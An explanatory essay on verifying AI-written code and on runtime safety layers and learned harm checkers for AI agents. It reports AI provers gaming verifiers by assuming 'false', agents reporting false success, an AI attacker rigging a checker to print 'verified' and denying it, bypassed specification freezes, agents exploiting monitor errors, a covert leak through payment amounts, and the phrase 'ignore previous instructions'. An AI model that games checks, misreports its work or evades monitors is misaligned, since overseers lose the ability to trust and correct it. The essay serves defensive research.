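The team's own system requires every component to refer to the specification, but the specification can still be weak. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures,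 but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also contribute.

A check called Post2Exe looks for weak specifications. It turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. The first sorting specification above would accept an empty list as the output for the input 3, 1, 2, which shows that the specification is too weak. On VeriContest, the team's system produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of them, or 41%, passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe. Programs that worked and had valid proofs often failed because their specifications did not match the task.

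An AI can also get a bad proof accepted. Dafny and Verus let a programmer write an assumption that the verifier takes as true. If that assumption is "false", everything follows from it, so the verifier accepts any program. Lean's `sorry` command stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues scanned for both tricks and stopped models from replacing a postcondition with "true". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an earlier system, AlphaVerus, whose model learned to pass the verifier by assuming "false". Another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its own candidate proofs as unsafe.

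EasyProver has stricter defences. The agent cannot edit the statement, and a separate tool compiles the finished file, rejects it if any proof is missing, and allows only approved axioms. In AEGIS, a different agent writes the statement before the prover sees it, so the prover cannot choose an easier one. These measures prevent cheating in the proof but cannot fix a weak statement. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language.

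### Checking the verifier's own answers

The verifier may be wrong even if the specification is good and the proof contains no tricks. Verus translates a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no input can violate the specification. As with the neural-network verifiers, people can easily check a counterexample, but they have nothing to inspect after an "unsatisfiable" result unless the solver also produces a certificate.

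Suppose a solver claims that no values of x and y meet these four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs only two steps. The first derives x and lists conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step lists x and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 fails. The checker uses only what each step lists, so it never has to search and can be small enough to verify.

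Small checkers have bugs too. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used proof checker, reads −010 as −8, because in some programming languages a leading zero marks a number as base 8. Given the conditions "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false", with the 10 written as 010, it treats them as contradictory and accepts a false proof. In all, Philipp reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, that could let a false claim pass. z3's developers closed all three reports they received, two of them with a fix.

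Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build better checkers. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code, about 132,000 lines of Rust and Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every step. A person decided what to build and reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications, but no human reviewed the rest.

Most certificate formats have two checkers. Agents write the first in Isabelle and prove that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. Other agents write a faster one in Rust and verify it with Verus, so that a mistake in one checker is likely to make the two disagree. After review, software freezes each specification so that the agents implementing it can't change it. A trust manifest lists the trusted base, including every assumption that a proof leaves unchecked. Separate agents rebuild and retest everything,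 because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.

Verus relies on z3, so verifying the Rust checkers with Verus brings back the solver that Philipp wanted to stop trusting. The agents therefore modified z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus had used. There were 3,726 queries, including those from 17 example programs, and all of them passed. The checking took about as long as Verus had taken. The Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus or z3, so the argument isn't circular.

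The agents' own tests were often misleading. The agents also wrote a tool to check the last step of Verus's translation into queries. Four of six independent reviews of the formal definitions behind the tool found serious errors while it was reporting complete success. One reviewer constructed a false proof that passed every check.

Philipp then planted defects to see which of them the system would accept.

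| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | Not retested |
| Error in the translation into queries | 39 | 0 | Not retested |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Code that prints a false verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, and all the failures came from the ordinary software around them. The freeze blocked changes through editing tools but not through simple text commands. An AI attacker altered the code that prints the result so that the code could print "verified" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. The fixes target these particular defects, so the last column is weaker evidence than it looks.

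Philipp concedes several further limits. The protective software runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent might find another way to disable it. All the agents come from one model family, so they may make the same mistakes. The front end of Verus, which first interprets the Rust program, still has to be trusted, and he knows of three bugs in it that let false statements pass. The successful queries come from his own examples and checkers, so they don't show how the method would perform on other people's programs.

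A frozen specification can still be wrong. The specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false certificate. A checker could meet this requirement while secretly copying its input to someone else, or while rejecting valid certificates whenever a hidden trigger appears. Proving that the checker meets the specification can't reveal either fault, and Philipp leaves it to human reviewers to notice what is missing.

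### Who writes the specification?

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But that rule would let in a thief with a stolen password, so even this specification needs more thought.

People also make mistakes in much simpler specifications. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in CLEVER, and the benchmark's developers accepted every finding. AI agents had flagged the errors, with arguments or counterexamples, when they could not complete a proof. An AI's failed proof can therefore sometimes expose a bad specification. This helps less when the specification is too weak, because the proof then succeeds easily.

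AIs can write plausible specifications themselves. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a valid specification for 78 of the 80 CLEVER tasks with sound reference specifications, by its own judgement and after inspection by the researchers. It could prove only 65 of these specifications equivalent to the reference. Many of the others followed a different but defensible reading of the English description.

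Suppose a user asks for a program that "removes duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3. She may want 1, 2, 3, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, with only the numbers that appeared once. Either reading can be specified precisely, and an AI could write a verified program for it. The AI can't learn from a proof which one she meant, but it could show her this list and ask which output she wants. She could answer without knowing any formal logic.

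Asking becomes more important when the same AI writes both the specification and the program. If it misreads the request, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. Using separate agents makes it harder for the one that writes the program to choose an easy specification, but it gives less protection against a shared misunderstanding, especially if the agents run on the same model. Testing the specification against wrong outputs can catch some of these errors, but only if the person or AI that supplies the outputs has understood the request.

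Expert review doesn't remove the problem either. Philipp's agents based some of their specifications on SMT-LIB, the published standard for the language programs use to send queries to solvers such as z3. Reviewers found that one of its definitions has a misplaced parenthesis and that another, taken literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents' specifications follow the standard's apparent meaning, and the reviews record each departure from its text.

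## A verified software layer that checks every action of an agent

A user can check a finished program before running it. An agent that pays bills or edits files is harder to check, because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Someone could verify its whole policy in advance, as in the gatekeeper design. Or the AI can stay unverified while a verified layer of ordinary software allows or blocks each action the AI requests.

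### Backup controllers and shields

Engineers have built such layers since the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates one of them, the Simplex architecture, to about twenty years earlier. Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple, certified one, and a certified decision module switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or isn't ready before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The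 earlier sorting specifications had no such limit on running time.

There is usually no single correct flight command, so a Simplex system checks the state a command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simple controller could recover from that state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex software for normal flight and a backup that uses control rules developed for the older 747. The aircraft should fly only in conditions where the backup could take over. Like the monitor on the tank's emergency drain, the layer has to act while recovery is still possible.

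The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a tight turn in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a layer doesn't get harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change that controller.

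In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace even the advance proof about the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built a similar layer, called a *shield*, for AIs that learn by trial and error. A program computes the shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment and a rule such as "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds". The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe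 actions or replaces its unsafe choices. This guarantees that the agent follows the rule from the start of training, when it still acts almost at random, but only if the simplified model allows for everything the real environment can do.

### A limit that holds for any agent

Language models act through an agentic framework, software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney verify the framework and treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions. In Dafny, they declare the AI as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must account for every action it could return. The proof therefore holds for a helpful model, a random number generator, and an AI that has read the framework's code and is trying to break its rules.

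Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to £1,000 in bills a day. The layer records the total paid so far and accepts a payment only if the amount is positive and the new total is at most £1,000. The total starts at 0, an accepted payment keeps it within the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. The recorded total therefore never exceeds £1,000, whatever the agent requests.

Moon and Varshney's theorem extends this argument to real software. It states that everything the layer does obeys the policy, for every sequence of actions an AI could choose, if two conditions hold:

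1. A simplified model of the layer obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. For the payments agent, the argument about the running total proves this.
2. The detailed model of the layer *refines* the simplified one. The two start in matching states, every step of the detailed model matches a step of the simplified one, and whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

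These conditions are enough because any run of the detailed model can be matched, step by step, with a run of the simplified model that takes the same actions. The first condition ensures that the simplified run is safe, and the second implies that the detailed run is then safe too. If a programmer forgot to add one kind of payment to the total, some step would have no match and Dafny would reject the proof.

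The proof doesn't show that the policy is right. If the company forgot to require positive amounts, an agent that had paid £400 could request a payment of −£300. The recorded total would fall to £100, and the software layer would then allow a payment of £900. If the bank ignored the negative payment, £1,300 would have left the account. Dafny would still accept the proof, because the recorded total never exceeds £1,000.

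### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code that offers an agent four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny translates the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted ones.

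Claude models wrote the specification, the models of the layer and the proofs. An AI that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property. Each result then had to pass three checks. The file had to compile, the proof had to fail when software removed most of its content, and the proof had to fail when an AI inserted a plausible mistake. If the proof still succeeded after either change, the specification was too weak.

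In four runs on two agents, every result passed all three checks, and Dafny proved every final statement in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent's workflow. But one safety rule had no effect in a comparison run where the AI could see the code. The second agent reads documents from an approved list, but the specification template had places only for file paths and tool calls. The AI noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read. When the code was hidden, the AI recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule applied. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that would reject any rule with nothing to apply to.

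The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions that match the detailed model to the simplified one, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that converts the AI's output into one of the allowed actions. It also includes an assumption called *effect exclusivity*, that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the layer. A payments agent with a web browser and the company's card number would violate this assumption because it could spend money without going through the layer.

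*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the same difficulty for older security software. A rule against sending messages works only if engineers have identified every way to send one, and some may be hard to find. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend limiting the agent to a narrow set of actions. If the agent may "run any command", the layer can't enforce much, because a command can do almost anything.

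Their model also leaves out concurrency. Suppose the agent has paid £400 and sends two requests for £600 at once. If the layer reads the total for both before it updates the total for either, both pass, bringing the total paid to £1,600. The proof also doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let attackers gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly a decade, until April 2026. They recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which isolates the whole program from the rest of the computer, although sandboxes themselves have no such proof.

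### Properties that depend on meaning

If the agent requests £900 to pay a false invoice, the layer allows the payment because it is within the limit. The layer receives an amount and a payee, and neither shows whether anyone delivered the goods.

Moon and Varshney call a property *boundary-enforceable* if it depends only on the requested action, its modelled effect and the recorded state of the system. Truthfulness and the absence of manipulation are not boundary-enforceable, because checking them requires interpreting what the AI wrote. The payments agent has requirements of both kinds.

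| Requirement | Can the layer enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Payments total at most £1,000 a day | Yes |
| Money goes only to approved suppliers | Yes, with a list of suppliers |
| Every payment matches a purchase order | Yes, with reliable records |
| Every invoice is genuine | No |
| The agent pays every genuine invoice on time | Not by refusing payments |
| Payments reveal no confidential information | Only through a stricter rule |

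The company can partly check whether an invoice is genuine by comparing it with its records. If another employee has to enter a purchase order before the agent can pay, a forger needs a matching order as well as an invoice. The trusted base then includes the order records, and a supplier can still get paid for goods it never sent. The daily limit of £1,000 caps losses from false invoices, but they could still reach £30,000 over 30 days.

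The last two rows illustrate limits that Schneider proved for any mechanism that only watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only *safety properties*, rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone later. The daily limit is a rule of this kind. "The agent eventually pays every invoice" is not, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but the layer can't enforce the deadline by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. It would have to make the payment itself, much as a Simplex backup takes over the controls.

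The layer also can't check whether an agent keeps a secret, but for a different reason. An agent that knows a colleague's salary could reveal two of its digits through the pence in a payment of £412.37. Whether this payment leaks anything depends on what the agent would have paid if the salary had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. The company could require each payment to match the amount on the purchase order. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block payments that differ for harmless reasons, such as a small delivery charge.

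Some newer systems try to make the policies more reliable. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into checks that take microseconds and use only facts from real tool results and users' messages, so an agent can't pass a check merely by claiming that an invoice is genuine. But the checks enforce a policy exactly as written, even if it is defective. *Tether* (2026) therefore has a language model write a Lean proof about the policy. For the policy used in its experiments, the proof shows that seven safety conditions hold after any sequence of permitted actions, of any length. A company could use this method to discover that its payment rule allows negative amounts, provided it had stated a condition about the money that leaves the account.

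A second language model could read the invoice and judge whether it looks genuine. *NOMOS* reports that a language-model verifier made simulations of an airline's customer service take 74% longer on average. The second model's judgement would also be learned behaviour, so the layer would no longer have a proof that covers every case.

### Can a proof about the model be universal?

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the range of attacks they cover. An *empirical* guarantee covers the cases someone has tested, a *distributional* one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a *universal* one covers every action the AI could choose. They place red teaming and interpretability at the lowest level, training from human feedback at the middle level, and only containment verification at the highest.

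Moon and Varshney's ranking leaves out formal proofs about networks. The proofs about the small aircraft networks are an exception to their claim that no method acting on the model can give a universal guarantee.

The check can also be built into the model. Suppose a neural network decides how much to pay, and its last step computes r − ReLU(r − x), where x is the amount proposed by the learned part and r is what remains of the daily limit. The result is x if x is at most r, and r otherwise, so the network can't exceed the limit, whatever parameters it learns in training. A universal proof about a model can therefore be as easy as one about a layer if it doesn't depend on the learned parameters.

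Proofs that follow the learned parameters aren't yet feasible for the language models that run today's agents, so a verified layer gives these agents a guarantee that analyzing their weights currently can't. The guarantee is "universal" in that it covers every action that reaches the layer, but it doesn't cover every way the system could fail.

Moon and Varshney add that the guarantee does not weaken as AIs become more capable, because its conditions concern ordinary code. This is true of the theorem, but the assumption of effect exclusivity becomes harder to satisfy, because a more capable AI is more likely to find an unknown flaw in the operating system or a way to act without going through the layer.

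### Safe actions that cost too much

A layer that refused every action would be safe but useless. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) notes that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent with no good way to continue. Its agent first writes a plan, which a verifier checks before the agent uses any tool. If the layer later blocks an action, the agent uses the plan to return to a permitted course. Across several benchmarks, this approach had 1.7 times the average success rate of the best alternatives, with no policy violations. Refusals can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that simple checks can raise success rates by preventing unnoticed database errors that would make the task impossible.

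The opposite problem is an action that the layer correctly accepts as safe but that wastes money. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, study this problem with a simulated home battery. A trusted solver can calculate a safe and economical action for every hour, but each calculation takes time, so an untrusted AI drafts four hours of actions at once. An exact verifier cuts the draft off before the first unsafe action, and a second check, which I call the cost check, can shorten it further.

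The cost check compares the draft's cost with the estimated cost of the solver's actions. Suppose the solver's actions would cost about £10 for the rest of the day and the tolerance is 4%, so the budget is £10.40. The first two drafted actions cost £3 and leave an estimated £7.20 still to spend, for a total of £10.20, which is within the budget. Adding the third or fourth action would bring the total to £11 or more, so the system carries out only the first two. It then looks for a new draft and calls the solver if no part of that draft is acceptable.

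With only the safety verifier, a simple forecasting program caused no violations but cost 44.5% more on average than using the solver every hour. Adding a learned cost check reduced the extra cost to 0.63% and avoided 60.4% of the solver calls. A stricter version of the check, which allows for errors in the estimate, reduced the extra cost to 0.02% and avoided 37.2% of the calls.

Zhou and colleagues then let six language models write the drafts, with a tolerance of 8%. None of them caused a violation when both checks were in place.

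| Model | Runs with violations, no checks | Extra cost, no checks | Extra cost, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | not comparable | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | not comparable | 3.2% |

The first four models were safe without any checks, so a safety layer alone would have changed nothing, and the household would still have paid at least a third more. On a larger problem, scheduling power stations, drafts from Qwen3-8B made the system 2.96 times as fast on average as using the solver at every step. They raised costs by 2.1% on average and by 15.5% in the worst run.

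The cost guarantee is weaker than the safety guarantee. The safety guarantee requires an exact verifier and a solver that always has a safe action available. The cost guarantee also requires a good estimate of future spending. Zhou and colleagues calibrate this estimate on earlier data, so the cost guarantee may fail when conditions change. In the power-station test, an attacker that tried to waste as much money as possible exceeded the nominal cost budget but caused no safety violations.

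A cost check would not catch the false invoice either. Unlike the battery system, which can calculate what electricity costs, the payments layer would need a way to determine that the £900 buys nothing.

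## A learned estimator of harm as the checker

A verified layer can't determine whether an invoice is genuine, but a learned model might estimate the probability that it is false. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a checker on this principle. An untrusted agent proposes an action, a separate AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is too high. Nobody has to prove anything about the agent. But the checker is also a trained network, so users still face the problem of verifying an AI before they have reason to trust it.

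### Bounding a risk that nobody knows

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a checker could guarantee if it reasoned perfectly. The checker starts with a list of theories about the world and gives each a prior weight, its probability before any evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to the observations, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Nobody has to define harm formally, but the checker needs data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves collecting such data to future work.

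Suppose the payments agent proposes to pay a £900 invoice, and the company blocks any payment with more than a 5% risk of fraud. The checker has three theories left.

| Theory | Weight | Risk of fraud | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is honest and careful | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| An employee of the supplier sometimes invents bills | 0.25 | 1% | 0.0025 |
| A criminal controls the supplier's email account | 0.05 | 40% | 0.0200 |

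The last column adds up to 0.0232, so the average risk is about 2.3% and a checker that uses the average allows the payment. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is 17 times as high. A checker could instead use the highest risk under any theory on the list, which is at least as high as the real risk if the list includes the true theory. However, almost any action is dangerous under some far-fetched theory on a long list, so a checker that considered them all would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk among plausible theories only.

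The method ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The third theory has a weight of 0.05 and the combined weight is 1, so it counts as plausible only if α is at most 0.05.

| α | Plausible theories | Highest risk | Decision | Chance that the bound always holds |
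|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All three | 40% | Block | At least 97% |
| 0.1 | First two | 1% | Allow | At least 70% |
| 0.5 | First only | 0.1% | Allow | No guarantee |

The bound in the last column is that the true risk of any action never exceeds its highest risk under a plausible theory. It holds with probability at least 1 − α/p, where p is the prior weight of the true theory, which the table assumes is 1/3 for each theory. A company that raises α until the payment goes through therefore gives up much of the guarantee.

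Gathering more evidence is a better way to clear the payment. Suppose the invoice lists the supplier's usual bank account, and this is three times as likely under each of the first two theories as under the third. The third theory's weight then falls to about 1.7%. With α = 0.02, that theory no longer counts, the highest risk under the remaining theories is 1%, and the bound still holds with probability at least 94%.

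The proof uses a supermartingale, like the certificate for the draining tank. Here the quantity whose average never grows is 1 divided by the weight of the true theory. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it lands heads two times in three. If both theories have weight 1/2, the quantity starts at 2. Heads raises it to 7/3 and tails lowers it to 5/3, so its average is still 2. With three equally weighted theories, the quantity starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 3/100. So with probability at least 97%, the true theory's weight always stays above 0.01, and the theory always counts as plausible when α is 0.01.

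Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed source. The checker picks the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, here the third, and uses its risk of 40%. With enough data, the true theory will have the largest weight. Another theory can then have a larger product only if its risk is higher than the true theory's, so the checker never uses a risk below the true one. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent's observations, which aren't independent because the agent's earlier actions affect what it sees next.

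Both results require the true theory to be on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. A complete theory of the world would be too large to use in practice, and finding bounds that need only partial theories remains an open problem.

Some theories also remain tied no matter how much data arrives. One might treat fraud as harm, and another might treat only *recorded* fraud as harm. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so evidence never changes their relative weights. An agent that falsified the records would cause no harm according to the second theory. If α is small enough, the first theory very probably stays plausible. The checker can then block the first attempt at tampering if that theory counts tampering as harmful.

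### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. The machine also has one hidden list, and a lever's average payout is the number of places where both lists have a one. Individual payouts vary around this average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with the same prior weight.

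The team compared several guardrails over 10,000 games. One was given the true list as a cheat, and it almost eliminated explosions when the permitted risk per turn was low. With a limit of 10% per turn, even this guardrail allowed many explosions, since 25 turns at a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one. A guardrail that averaged over theories had no explosions at low limits but many at higher ones.

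The worst-case guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few levers and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, and at some settings it had both more explosions and lower earnings. The theorem is a reason to prefer the worst case to the average, but the experiment adds little support.

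The theorem guarantees little here because the true list has a prior weight of only 1/1,024, so the guarantee disappears once α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer levers. When a lever's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk.

### Training a predictor without goals

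With 1,024 theories, a computer can update each theory's weight exactly, but a checker for real agents would have to approximate the calculation with a neural network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. The paper also argues that it would become safer with more computing power, because the correct probabilities are the single best solution to its training objective, and more computing power should bring the network closer to them.

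Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to build this system. The most detailed safety case for the system is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). They worry that language models can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating human text, and that rewarding a model for answers people like can teach it to influence its users. Their training method is meant to avoid both problems.

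Software first labels each item of training data as a fact or as something that someone said. Facts include direct measurements, proved theorems and the output of programs. The software turns most other text into a record such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward", which is true even though the claim in it is false. The network then learns to explain why people made these claims, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. The sentence "I don't want to be switched off" becomes evidence about whoever wrote it, so the network has no reason to adopt the wish as its own. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the labelling software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

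The training data are also fixed in advance, and nothing that happens after the network answers a question can affect its training, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Developers must not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts were in use, because a forecaster can improve its record by making its own forecasts come true.

The 2026 guardrail replaces the worst case over theories with the network's overall probability of harm, which is an average like the 2.3% above. It blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with withholding it. The safety argument is also relative to this average, so a network that reports 2.3% counts as honest if the evidence supports that figure, even if the true risk is 40%. Many small increases in risk can add up, so the argument also requires the assumption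 that the total stays acceptable when the estimates are correct.

### Will a predictor stay a predictor?

An old objection is that a predictor can influence the world just by answering questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that even a perfectly confined AI that answers questions could persuade its controllers to give it more control. One remedy it proposes is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers that are probably safe. A checker that can only allow or block an action comes close to this, although Scientist AI may also give written explanations, which leave more room for persuasion.

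Forecasts can also fulfil themselves without any intention to persuade. Suppose a bank will probably survive if an AI forecasts a 5% risk of collapse, but a published forecast of 90% would make customers withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Either forecast would be accurate if published. The 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 design, separate software chooses between self-consistent forecasts by a published rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

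Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a number that starts at 0 and drifts up or down at random, where published forecasts can influence the drift. A network that fully has this property must treat up and down alike, so any pull towards 5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, but it could still steer it towards 0. Bengio and colleagues require the property only of the training process, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that the property is difficult to test from outside.

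Even if training never rewards a hidden goal, it might produce one by accident. According to the main theorem of the 2026 paper, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with about the same score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training raises this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small, and in practice nobody can calculate either directly.

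Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to suggest that R is tiny. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the figures illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

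But the example is much less reassuring without independence. The same parameters produce all 10,000 judgements, so a network that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make every one of these errors for that single reason. The share of dangerous networks could then be close to one in 100.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous networks. A critic could reply that a network might develop an internal goal because pursuing it happens to help with prediction. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would have to give many coordinated wrong answers, which would worsen its training score, or reveal the goal in its written explanations. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words. Red teams could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous networks, but a failed search wouldn't show that R is small.

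In its announcement of the paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

In a LawZero study of existing language models, Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. All the models they tested, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. If so, good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves afterwards. The study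 didn't test Scientist AI itself.

### An agent that looks for the checker's mistakes

A network with no goals can still make mistakes, and the agent it monitors may look for them. The 2024 bound covers every action an agent could propose, so searching wouldn't help the agent if the weights were exact. An approximate checker doesn't have this protection. Suppose α is 0.02 and the network gives the email-theft theory a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05. The theory no longer counts as plausible, the highest risk falls from 40% to 1%, and the checker allows the payment.

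The 2026 paper proves that, with enough training, the network will almost never be confident when the correct probability is uncertain. The proof assumes that the network's answers converge to the correct probabilities, and "almost never" refers to the questions that arise in use. But an agent influences which questions arise, and it may propose exactly the actions that the network misjudges. The theorem about dangerous networks doesn't help either, because it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, while an agent may need only one wrong approval. Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes and adversarial questions from their safety argument. Their 2024 list of open problems already included how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

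They suggest several defences. The checker can leave a wide safety margin and block actions when it is unsure. Its labelled data may also protect it from some tricks, because if an invoice contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the data records that someone wrote those words and doesn't treat them as an instruction. A company can add a verified spending limit, so that a mistaken approval costs at most £1,000 a day. Only the spending limit comes with a proof, and it doesn't depend on the network.

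A small program can check a formal certificate however capable the AI that produced it is, but a learned checker needs to be about as capable as the agent it checks. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the checker should be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. For today's most capable agents, such a checker would probably have to be a network far too large for current tools to verify.

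Verifying the checker would also require a specification of its correct answers, which in this design are the exact Bayesian probabilities. Nobody can calculate these outside small problems like the slot machine. Developers can still test whether the network's answers are consistent, for example whether rewording a question changes the estimate. But a network that estimates a 1% risk of fraud for every wording of the question passes this test even if the true risk is 40%.

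## How strong a guarantee each design needs

Consistency tests on a learned checker are much weaker evidence than a proof about a program, and several kinds of evidence fall in between. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on an eleven-level scale, according to what the verifier establishes.

| Level | Evidence | What a user knows after a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | No figure for the risk |
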